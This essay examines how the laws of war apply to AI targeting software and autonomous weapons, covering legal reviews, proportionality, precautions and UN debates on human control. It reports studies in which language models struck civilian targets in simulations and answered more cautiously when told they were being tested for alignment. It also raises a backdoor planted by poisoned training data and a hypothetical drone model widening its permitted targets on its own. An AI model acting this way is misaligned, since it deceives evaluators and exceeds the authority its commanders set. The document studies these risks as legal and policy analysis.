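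The answer depends heavily on how the officials wrote the first approval. If it set a limit of 3 per cent errors in every season, version 2 exceeds that limit in the snow tests and falls outside the approval. If it covered only "software that recognises launchers", the programme's managers could argue that nothing important has changed. A careful reviewer would keep version 1 for winter use and test version 2 on many more snow pictures, because sixteen errors in total are too few to settle the matter. Meanwhile, the reviewer might approve version 2 for snow-free conditions. If the army sends the drone to a desert, the reviewer has to start again even with the same model, because a new environment can also take a weapon outside its approval.

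The legal review doesn't work if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which personnel depend without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not define a material change, and the supplier might regard version 2 as a routine improvement. The contract should therefore require notice of every change and let the reviewer decide which ones matter.

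### Does decision-support software need a review?

Article 36 covers a "means or method of warfare" as well as a weapon, and lawyers disagree about whether those words include software that only advises. Those who would exclude it argue that such software injures nobody. A person selects the target and a weapon destroys it, so the software resembles a map or binoculars. Directive 3000.09 similarly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Reviewing every planning tool would also take lawyers' time for software that has little effect on who gets hurt.

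The opposing argument is that the software influences the strike. If an approver sees only a machine's ranked list, an error in the list can redirect an attack as surely as a faulty guidance unit can. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal concerns US definitions and doctrine, so adopting it would not by itself settle what Article 36 means. It is also unclear, according to Just Security, where the Pentagon's definitions would place AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

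The word "method" offers a better basis for review than "means" because it refers to the way an armed force fights. A lawyer need not show that Maven is a weapon, and can instead ask whether approving hundreds of machine-recommended targets a day is a new method of warfare. However, this reading might also cover a change in staff routine that involves no AI. A workable limit would be to review software only when a mistake could change what the force attacks and the approver has no independent evidence that would reveal the mistake. Under that test, a ranking tool could need review while a map display would not.

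Governments have not agreed on such a test, but they can review the software without conceding that Article 36 requires them to. The White House memorandum already calls for testing all the AI that US national security agencies adopt, whether or not it is part of a weapon. That testing could provide much of the evidence for a legal review, but someone would still have to consider whether using the software would be lawful.

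### How far frozen versions and repeated tests can help

Supporters of commercial models can reply that the army can solve most of these problems by approving one version for one task, locking the instruction, and repeating the tests whenever anything changes. Wei and Shu recommend controlling versions and being able to return to an earlier one, but their paper is conceptual and does not test the idea.

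This is a strong reply for the launcher drone. The model can run on the drone itself, where it stays the same until someone loads another. Locking the instruction cuts the number of trials from 90,000 to 9,000. Tests also measure what the model does regardless of what the supplier discloses about its training, so secrecy is a smaller obstacle. But tests are much less likely to reveal deliberate tampering. Someone who corrupted the training data could teach the model to ignore any vehicle with a certain painted pattern, and ordinary test pictures would almost never include that pattern.

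Freezing a model also gives the enemy time to learn how to fool it. Soldiers who capture a drone can try decoys on it until one works, and that decoy will then fool every drone with the same version. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to demonstrate, before fielding, that the army can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a correction that reaches the front in a day cannot first go through months of trials. Automated tests on stored pictures can partly replace those trials if the army keeps adding pictures of the enemy's latest decoys.

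The reply is much weaker for a language model that thousands of staff use for decision support. The army cannot lock the instruction because staff write their own questions, and one officer may ask for a summary while another asks which radar to strike first. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier also has to agree to keep the old version available. US policy discourages keeping old versions, because the White House memorandum orders faster adoption of the newest models to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Each new model adopted under that order will need fresh evidence for the tasks that affect targeting, and reviewers will have less time to collect it.

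## Applying the rules of attack: distinction, proportionality and precautions

A legal review covers a weapon's normal uses, but a commander still has to apply the rules of attack each time troops use the weapon. Staff who rely on a decision-support system have to apply the same rules to every target the system proposes.

Four articles of Additional Protocol I contain most of these rules. Article 48 states the basic duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Article 51 protects civilians and bans indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, Article 52 defines which objects an armed force may attack, and Article 57 lists the precautions. Applying the rules involves some measurement, such as locating a vehicle or estimating a blast radius, which a model may do well. It also requires someone to interpret what people are doing and to weigh harm to civilians against a military gain.

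### Recognising an object and judging its status

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Image-recognition software can identify a vehicle correctly without establishing that it meets these conditions. A rocket launcher that has been hitting supply trucks meets both. A burnt-out launcher of the same type meets neither, yet the software may label both "launcher" with equal confidence. A timber lorry is normally civilian but becomes a military objective if the enemy uses it to carry rockets.

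Soldiers and civilians often share railways, bridges and power stations. Military writers call these "dual-use" targets, but Drinkall points out that the law has no middle category. A railway station either meets the test in Article 52 or remains a civilian object. If it meets the test, the attacker still has to consider the passengers under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

People are harder to judge than objects because their legal status can change in seconds while they look much the same. Article 41 protects soldiers who clearly express an intent to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they stop fighting and do not try to escape. They may still be in uniform with a rifle within reach. A soldier with raised arms may be surrendering or waving to a comrade, and an observer has to work out which from the rest of the scene.

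Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard sheep keeps that protection, but one who fires at a patrol loses it, generally until going home. Lawyers dispute how this applies to people who fight repeatedly. Even software that reliably detects rifles could not separate these cases, because they differ in what the farmer is doing and when.

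The Protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. It doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Recognition software typically gives each detection a score, and someone has to choose the score above which it reports a target. That choice is partly legal, even if an engineer makes it, because it sets how much doubt is acceptable. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if testers have checked that nine in ten detections with that score are correct.

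The ICRC's proposal to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would avoid many of these problems. A drone that may attack only rocket launchers would not have to distinguish farmers from fighters, but it could still encounter a launcher whose crew is surrendering or one with a family sheltering beside it.

### Why a low error rate can still produce mostly civilian targets

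Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are military. A recognition system correctly flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 95 military vehicles and 198 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or 293 in total.

The system classifies about 98 per cent of vehicles correctly, but 68 per cent of those it flags as military are civilian. Civilian vehicles are so common in this area that the small fraction it flags by mistake outnumbers the military vehicles, nearly all of which it flags correctly.

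| Version of the example | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| Catches every military vehicle | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% of civilian vehicles | 95 | about 10 | 9% |
| Original system where half the vehicles are military | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |

Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the civilian share to about 9 per cent, whereas finding the last five military vehicles hardly changes it. That rate is hard to prove because it would take about 3,000 trials without a false flag.

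The table's last row puts the original system on a road near the front, where half the traffic is military and only 2 per cent of the vehicles it flags are civilian. A supplier cannot give one figure for what share of the system's targets will be civilian, because that depends on the traffic. The commander has to estimate the mix of vehicles for the area and hour of the attack, and may be able to reduce the share of civilian vehicles by choosing a different road or time.

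The law does not set an acceptable share of civilian vehicles among those flagged. But in the original example, a flagged vehicle is more likely to be civilian than military, so a commander who attacked on the flag alone could hardly claim to have verified the target. The same flag might be a useful lead for an analyst. If the analyst used other evidence to reject 95 per cent of the false flags while keeping all the correct ones, about ten civilian vehicles would remain, as with the much better system. An analyst who only looked at the same blurred picture would probably repeat some of the software's mistakes.

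### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even when the target is a military objective, the attack must be proportionate. Under Article 51, attackers must weigh the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They must judge this before they strike, based on what they expect to happen. An attack may therefore have been unlawful even if it unexpectedly kills nobody, or lawful even if it kills more people than anyone could have foreseen.

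Expected civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose a strike on a rocket launcher will probably kill two people in a nearby farmhouse. If the launcher is about to fire on a field hospital, destroying it offers a large military advantage. If it has run out of rockets and its crew is abandoning it, the advantage may be slight. The casualty estimate is the same in both cases, but the legal answer may differ. The advantage also depends on the commander's plan and on whether other troops could deal with the launcher more safely.

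Proportionality is a judgement, and no formula sets how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher can justify. Reasonable commanders can disagree about borderline cases, but not every answer is acceptable. They should all agree that flattening an occupied block of flats to kill one sentry is disproportionate.

US planners estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, a figure that Drinkall calls the non-combatant casualty value. If the estimate reached a set threshold, the strike needed approval from a much higher level, which could mean the secretary of defense. Drawing on leaked documents and testimony gathered by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, Drinkall reports a threshold of 30 expected deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. These thresholds determined who had to approve a strike and were not legal limits. A strike below the threshold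 could still be unlawful, for example if it was expected to kill one civilian for almost no military gain.

A machine's estimate may inform the decision in the same way. Software can calculate how far fragments will fly, and a model might estimate from the time of day how many people are likely to be indoors. But a single average can hide information the commander needs. An average of one person in a house could mean that one farmer is certainly there, or that there is a 90 per cent chance the house is empty and a 10 per cent chance that ten people are inside. In the second case, another hour of watching could show whether the house is empty. The software should therefore display the range of outcomes and how old its information is. Staff also have to add injuries and damage to homes, which Article 51 counts but an estimate of deaths leaves out.

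There is more disagreement about whether software could also do the weighing. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the usual standard of what a reasonable military commander would decide could be adapted for machines. Jensen also quotes a doubt raised by the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. A system that learns from examples needs precise labels, but the law's terms may be vague on purpose, to leave room for context and let people challenge a commander's reasoning later.

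A developer could try to supply those labels by asking experienced officers and lawyers to judge thousands of invented attacks, then training a model to predict their verdicts. The model might give a useful warning when a proposed strike resembled ones that nearly all the experts had rejected. It would help least where they had split evenly, which is when a commander most wants advice. A prediction of what most experts would say also doesn't explain why the military gain from an attack justified the harm to civilians, and the commander may have to explain that at an inquiry.

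### Taking precautions and cancelling an attack

Article 57 sets out the steps attackers must take to apply the other rules. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and they must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that puts civilians in the least danger.

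Which precautions are feasible depends on the situation. According to *Principle of precautions*, a guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, the law requires more care when the risk to civilians is greater. Better tools can also require an armed force to do more. If staff can take a minute to search every available map for schools near a target, they can hardly claim that the search was not feasible. Those verifying a target also have to check for early errors, like the one apparently behind the Minab school strike.

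A decision-support tool can help planners choose between targets, but only if its designers include danger to civilians in the comparison. Suppose two launchers threaten the same road, one in an empty quarry and one beside a clinic. A tool that ranks targets only by military value might put the launcher beside the clinic first because it holds one more rocket. Planners would then have to notice the quarry launcher further down the list and recognise that attacking it would bring nearly the same advantage.

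Many people already share these tasks. Jensen recounts the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a target hidden by bad weather, relying on colleagues and the aircraft's systems for the intelligence and legal analysis. Jensen uses the case to argue that Article 57 covers everyone who plans or decides on an attack, including senior commanders. The example makes it unreasonable to insist that the person who releases a weapon must always see the target. But other people have checked the pilot's particular target, whereas nobody has checked a target that a drone finds by itself.

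The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest precaution to reconcile with a drone that operates without human oversight. It applies once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Attackers can meet this duty only if they receive current information and can still stop the weapon.

Many ordinary weapons fail the second condition once they are in flight. Jensen accepts that nobody can recall an artillery shell, and treats the duty to cancel as continuing until launch. But a drone that searches for two hours gives civilians far more time to enter the area than a shell does. In the 45 seconds a shell might take to land, a person can walk about 60 metres, roughly the distance from the launcher to the farmhouse. In two hours, a family could drive in from 100 kilometres away. The commander's information about who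 is nearby may therefore be badly out of date when the drone strikes, even if it would have been sound for a shell.

Jensen holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, using evidence from outside or from its own sensors. The drone's radio link is jammed, so it must rely on its own sensors. A model trained only to recognise launchers might not respond when children run out of the farmhouse. The army could add software that detects people near the target and breaks off the attack, but it would have to test that software too. It could also cut the search from two hours to ten minutes, so that the commander's last look at the area is still useful.

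Article 57 requires constant care and all feasible precautions in choosing a weapon, so a commander who could use a drone with a working camera link would need a good reason to send one that cannot transmit what its sensors detect. An army might object that it has not broken the duty to cancel an attack, because nothing "becomes apparent" if nobody is watching. That is a possible reading of the clause on cancelling, but the other duties in Article 57 would still apply.

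### How language models have applied the rules in tests

In an October 2025 study of whether language models choose lawful targets, Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 90 simulated conflicts.

Each simulation had six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as railway stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with ten runs in each of three settings based on the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

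Two of the study's measures count strikes on civilian and on dual-use targets. The other two estimate civilian deaths from those strikes, one as an average and the other as the worst single strike in each run. Drinkall took the death estimates from past attacks, assigning 5 deaths to a strike on a bridge, 30 to one on a railway station and 210 to one on a hospital.

| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average strikes on civilian targets per run |
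|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

All three models also struck dual-use targets about 15 to 17 times per run, with no clear difference between models. As the conflicts continued, the models chose more harmful civilian and dual-use targets, and the average expected deaths per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

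The menu named every target, so the civilian strikes were not recognition errors. A model that struck the hospital had picked an action labelled as a strike on a hospital. This is worrying in software meant to suggest plans, even though civilian strikes were a small share of all actions. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a run, and Llama 3.1 used between three and four of these on average to attack civilian targets.

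The percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would propose an unlawful strike to a real headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that the death estimates are rough and that the menu may have encouraged aggression, because half its options were strikes. The study had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether officers given the same menu would have done better. The sample was also small. Gemini's 16.7 per cent is five runs out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 34 per cent.

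Newer models have replaced all three, and there are newer tests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about US military law and ethics. The best scored 95.4 per cent. In one sample question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians, and the model has to pick the main constraint. The correct option restates the proportionality rule, so the model does not have to make the difficult judgement of whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

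GPT-4o shared first place in this test, yet it struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two studies used very different tasks, but together they are good evidence that a model can state the rules and still choose actions that break them.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how models apply the law. It gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised, and asked for a plan. Many scenarios involved dilemmas such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the law in 92.0 per cent of the decisions where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so in only 31.0 to 38.5 per cent.

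Disproportionate force was the largest category of violation, at 38 per cent, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27 per cent. The models that identified fewer of the legal constraints also broke more of them, which suggests that many violations came from overlooking a rule. Asking models to reason before answering is easy and raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, but the best model still reached only 94.5 per cent.

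The results for small models matter most for weapons, because a drone without a radio link has to carry its model on board. Developers often compress models to fit on such hardware by storing their internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to the smallest Llama model, its legal compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. An army that deploys a compressed model therefore cannot rely on tests of the full version. But these figures are for language models that write plans, and do not apply to a small image-recognition model that only detects launchers.

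Li and colleagues also removed or contradicted parts of the intelligence. They scored the resulting plans from 0 to 1 for military quality, not legality. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the sentences were missing, and to 0.48 when the same share contained conflicting reports. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the other. Under Article 57, conflicting reports are a reason to check again or hold fire.

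Three language models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, did the scoring, using checklists written by military law experts. All three were also being tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, they agreed with human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Judging errors of that size could explain the gap of a few points between the leading models, but not the gap between leading and small models. The scenarios were unusually difficult, so an 8 per cent violation rate should not be read as a forecast for routine targeting.

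A model may also behave better in a test than in actual use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than those in the other tests. Adding a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.72 to 7.29. Without the sentence, the chance of success influenced the answer most in 17 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the most influence in 12.

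That experiment was about starting wars rather than choosing targets, so it does not prove that legal compliance scores are inflated. But it is a reason for assessors to run targeting tests with and without such a cue, and to make some of the tests look like ordinary staff work.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers also fail these tests, sometimes terribly. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may see a car approaching without slowing down. The driver may be carrying a bomb, or may be a parent who has misunderstood a signal. Waiting three more seconds could show which, but it could also get the soldier killed. A robot could wait, because the army would lose only a machine, and it would not shoot out of anger over a comrade's death.

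Machines might also leave better evidence. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A weapon that recorded every detection and decision could provide evidence that soldiers might withhold out of loyalty to their unit, but only if the armed force kept the records and let investigators see them.

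Jensen argues that Article 57 requires attackers to carry out an analysis but does not say that a human must do it. In his view, the standard should be the best possible application of the law rather than the best that humans can manage. He quotes a 2019 statement by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney regarded human control as a useful means of following the law.

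The ICRC still insists on human judgement. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it adds that AI systems must enable people to exercise that judgement. The wording of Article 57 partly supports the ICRC, since "those who plan or decide upon an attack" most naturally means people. Jensen could answer that commanders still plan and decide when they choose to send an autonomous weapon. The text does not clearly settle whether that choice is enough, and he reports that governments had reached no consensus on this by 2020.

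There are also practical replies. *Warfare* mentions hacking, bias and software faults, all of which are more serious when many drones run the same software. One soldier may mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier while the next recognises it, but a fleet of identical drones could all make the same mistake at once.

How long the robot at the checkpoint waits before firing also depends on its orders. An army that is short of robots, or worried about the troops behind them, may set them to fire early. A machine feels no rage, but it also feels none of the pity or reluctance that sometimes leads soldiers to hold fire or refuse an unlawful order. Fear and anger plainly cause some war crimes, but removing all emotion would not necessarily reduce the total.

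Researchers could settle part of this dispute by showing soldiers and a recognition system the same drone footage, giving both the same time to decide, and counting how many civilians each would have attacked and how many real threats each missed. They should also test soldiers working with the system, since that is often the realistic alternative. Such a test might overstate how well soldiers perform in combat, because they would be rested and in no danger. It might also overstate how well the system performs, unless someone tried as hard to deceive it as an enemy would. Neither Drinkall nor Li and colleagues made such a comparison, so their results do not show whether the models are better or worse than people.

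Jensen's argument supports early use less than it may seem to. He says that autonomous weapons may one day do the required analysis as well as people or better, but he accepts that no state may use a weapon that cannot apply the rules. He and the ICRC should therefore agree that the evidence is missing for a commercial model that nobody has tested for the task. They would disagree about a later model that had passed every test, because Jensen would let it select targets and the ICRC would still require human judgement.

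## Deciding where a human must control the use of force

Suppose tests show that the launcher drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher less often than trained soldiers do. An assessor still has to know whether the law also requires a person to control the strike. The assessor mainly needs test evidence unless the law requires such control, in which case the army must also show who exercises it, when and how.

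### Human control or lawful results?

The argument for requiring human control starts with whom the law addresses. Article 57 refers to people who plan or decide on an attack. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the Weapons Convention's expert group (the GGE on LAWS), likewise places obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". If no person judged whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, nobody fulfilled the duty to make that judgment, even if the strike hurt no one.

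In the September debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate said that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and then be able to direct or limit the weapon accordingly. Panama's delegate added that human control helps to establish who is responsible for a war crime involving the weapon.

Israel's delegate replied that control and judgement are "possible means of supporting compliance" with the rules, not a rule themselves. An army could comply through the weapon's design, its mission settings and the decision to activate it, without anyone supervising it afterwards. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate similarly said that the wording the group finally accepted sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia calls human control important for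 compliance but wants each state to choose what form that control takes.

The law judges whether an attack was proportionate by what the attacker expected, so results alone cannot settle the question, and someone has to form that expectation. Israel and Turkey could accept this and still say that a commander may form it before launch. The ICRC told the September meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require control over its effects in a specific attack. Israel, Turkey and the ICRC could therefore all allow some weapons to operate without a radio link.

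They disagree about what a person must still be able to do after activation. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who studies the woodland before launching the two-hour search has taken care but has no capacity to respond if a family then stops beside the launcher. If the law requires capacity, the commander must shorten the search or use software that detects people.

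Singapore's delegate objected that nobody can keep such a capacity throughout an engagement with incoming missiles, which may last only seconds. Norway answered that a person needs it only when the law requires a judgement. The duty of constant care in Article 57 can require a new judgement when circumstances change, so a decision made before activation will not always be enough.

Norway's reading fits Article 57 better, because an army could otherwise escape the duty to cancel an attack by choosing a weapon that nobody can stop. But no treaty contains a general rule on human control of weapons, which supports the governments that deny having accepted one. At an earlier meeting, Austria argued that states may add to the law, as they did when they agreed a convention on cluster munitions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A legal adviser should therefore distinguish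 what the law requires now from what a government would like it to require.

### What the rival wordings would demand

Campaigners have long called for "meaningful human control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* says the phrase means that people keep enough oversight, judgement and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, particularly the choice of targets. It also reports that China supports the idea. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that people should exercise this control at the time of the attack, not long before. Just Security reports a common criticism that the phrase is vague about what counts as meaningful control and who must exercise it.

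US Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it, which is that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission. A defence against drones may need less human input during the fight than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) does in a city. The article also warns that a rigid control rule could force operators into constant manual operation. That would be a serious drawback, but Norway and Pakistan, which want strong wording on control, both say they are not asking for constant direct control.

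US delegates rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The US wording is hard to enforce because the armed force that wants the weapon decides how much human judgement is appropriate, and a test of good faith focuses on the commander's honesty rather than on what the weapon can do.

The December 2025 draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording also varies with the situation, but the draft went on to list measures that states "should" take:

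- have a human assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

By September 2026 the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Israel supported the new order because people could easily read the old one as requiring continuous human control. Britain's delegate argued that a person's actions are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Pakistan's delegate feared that leaving "human" off "control" could suggest that a machine might control itself, and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both "control" and "judgment". Greece had preferred the earlier order but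 accepted the change because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. According to another United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a later meeting that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators removed the references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria's delegate complained that a few governments had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

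The report shows what wording governments could tolerate, but it is not a treaty and does not by itself oblige an army to do anything. The November conference gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist reported. The table applies each phrase to the drone that hunts for launchers without a radio link.

| Wording | What the army would probably have to show |
|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | That a person can judge the actual attack; on a strict reading, the drone fails |
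| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | That the officials approving the weapon consider a decision before launch sufficient |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | That limits on targets, area, time and strikes keep the effects within what the commander anticipated |
| "Control and human judgment" | That people have set controls that keep its use lawful; governments dispute whether settings made before launch are enough |

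### Control at design, activation and attack

People who make decisions at a later stage of an attack generally have more recent information but less time to use it. Engineers have some control when they design the weapon, because they choose the score at which the software reports a launcher and can add a timer, or a detector that breaks off the attack when people are near. But they know nothing about the farmhouse. The commander who activates the drone has a map and recent pictures of the area, but can't see who will arrive later. An operator watching the attack could see children running from the house, but might have only seconds to react.

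An army that does not have a person approve each shot has to rely more on limits set earlier. The most basic limit is the type of target, but the weapon still determines which objects belong to that type. As the chair explained it, the September definition makes the same distinction as Directive 3000.09 between a particular formation that personnel have selected and a whole class of targets.

Limits on area and duration reduce how many civilian objects the weapon encounters. Suppose the drone passes 60 civilian lorries in two hours and has a 1 per cent chance of attacking each. If it finds no launcher first, the chance that it attacks a lorry is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the commander cuts the search to 20 minutes and the drone passes only ten lorries, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, even though the software's error rate for each lorry is unchanged.

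A limit on the number of engagements matters most for weapons that can strike repeatedly and for drones sent in groups. Twenty such drones on separate two-hour searches would hit an average of about nine lorries if they found no launchers. An army that sent two drones and examined the results before sending more could stop after two mistakes. The chair's September draft dropped the reference to the number of engagements, on the view that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the reference to be restored. Norway described a pause for renewed authorisation as a very practical way to keep the weapon in line with the commander's intent.

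Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2025 that being able to switch a weapon off helps only if there is enough time to do it. Jamming would make a remote switch useless on the launcher drone. The December draft would have accepted a mechanism that disables the drone automatically, such as a timer. A timer ends the search but doesn't respond to the family beside the launcher, so it cannot fully replace an operator.

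These limits also have to stay fixed during the mission, which may be harder to ensure with a language model that interprets written instructions. If the model found no launchers and concluded that attacking their supply lorries would serve the same purpose, it would have widened the type of target without permission. The December draft barred only "significant" changes of this kind. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers worried about the word "significant". Israel wanted to bar only changes that would violate the law, arguing that some lawful updates need no human involvement at the time. Turkey similarly said that a weapon may navigate and protect itself within parameters that a person has authorised. An army could accept both points and still lock the list of permitted targets, because a drone can steer around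 a hill without changing what it may attack.

### A ship's gun, a munition over a town and a list of targets

A ship's missile-defence gun can meet most versions of a human-control requirement even if no one approves each shot. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so waiting for a person to confirm the target could get the crew killed. The crew can instead restrict the gun to fast objects closing on the ship and switch on its automatic mode only when an attack is likely. They must also switch that mode off when a friendly helicopter approaches. Few civilian objects at sea resemble an incoming missile, which makes a decision made at activation much more reliable.

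The same limits work badly for a loitering munition over a town. Even if it is restricted to military vehicles, civilians may walk past them. A search area of one square kilometre might contain thousands of residents, and a street that was empty at launch may be crowded ten minutes later. The commander would have to judge proportionality for places and moments nobody has yet seen. If the radio link works, an operator should approve each target at the time of the attack, because that precaution is feasible. If jamming makes approval impossible, the commander would need unusually good evidence that the area will stay clear of civilians, or should use another weapon.

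A ranked target list raises the reverse problem. The software influences which targets a person considers, even though that person approves every strike and so appears to have control at the point of attack, where campaigners want it. Limiting the number of approvals may do more to correct this than a geographic limit, which does little. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, ten minutes of review for each would take about 57 hours of staff time. Four reviewers working eight hours each would have less than six minutes per target. Knowing whether people check such recommendations properly, even with enough time, requires separate evidence.

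The Geneva wordings would not normally cover the list, because the expert group was writing about weapons that can attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system". But EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the adopted definition could cover separate sensors and analysis software whose output feeds a weapon. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. If an army connects its ranking software to drones that can strike without approval, the software might count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review.

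### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC would prohibit the autonomous weapons that are hardest to control and restrict the rest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it backed a prohibition, already in the group's July draft, on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also defended the draft's requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

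Governments disagreed about these terms in September, according to another United Nations transcript. Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Australia's delegate suggested that a system needs to be predictable enough to inform human judgement, and Ukraine's said it was common sense that any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon. Britain is right that the words set no measurable threshold, but neither does "excessive" in the proportionality rule. Deleting the three terms does not permit unpredictable weapons, because commanders must still be able to limit a weapon's effects. According to the chair, the adopted report also requires that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

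The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and on any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ban would prohibit a drone that searched for men carrying rifles, however accurate it was, but it would not stop a drone from destroying a tank with a crew inside, because the tank triggers the strike.

The ICRC gives several reasons. It finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Even in a remote trench that no civilian would enter, a soldier may be trying to surrender. A model that recognised surrender very reliably would weaken this part of the ICRC's case, but not the rest. The ICRC is also concerned that police might later use the weapons, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a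 last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to normal service. A weapon whose target profile includes the bus could strike after the bus has become civilian again, whereas a tank is unlikely to lose its military status.

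The restriction has a military drawback, because it would also stop an autonomous weapon from attacking a lorry full of enemy rockets until a person approved the strike. The missile-defence gun could keep operating, and the launcher drone might qualify if its effects were predictable enough. The July draft contained neither addition, although earlier drafts had included the limit to objectives by nature.

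### Dignity and the Martens clause

Some opponents would reject weapons that target people even if they never hit a civilian. They believe a person should not die because sensor readings matched a pattern. A soldier deciding whether to shoot can recognise the enemy as a human being and hold back, but a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) lists the loss of human dignity among its reasons for a ban. A lower error rate doesn't answer this objection, which also applies to correct strikes.

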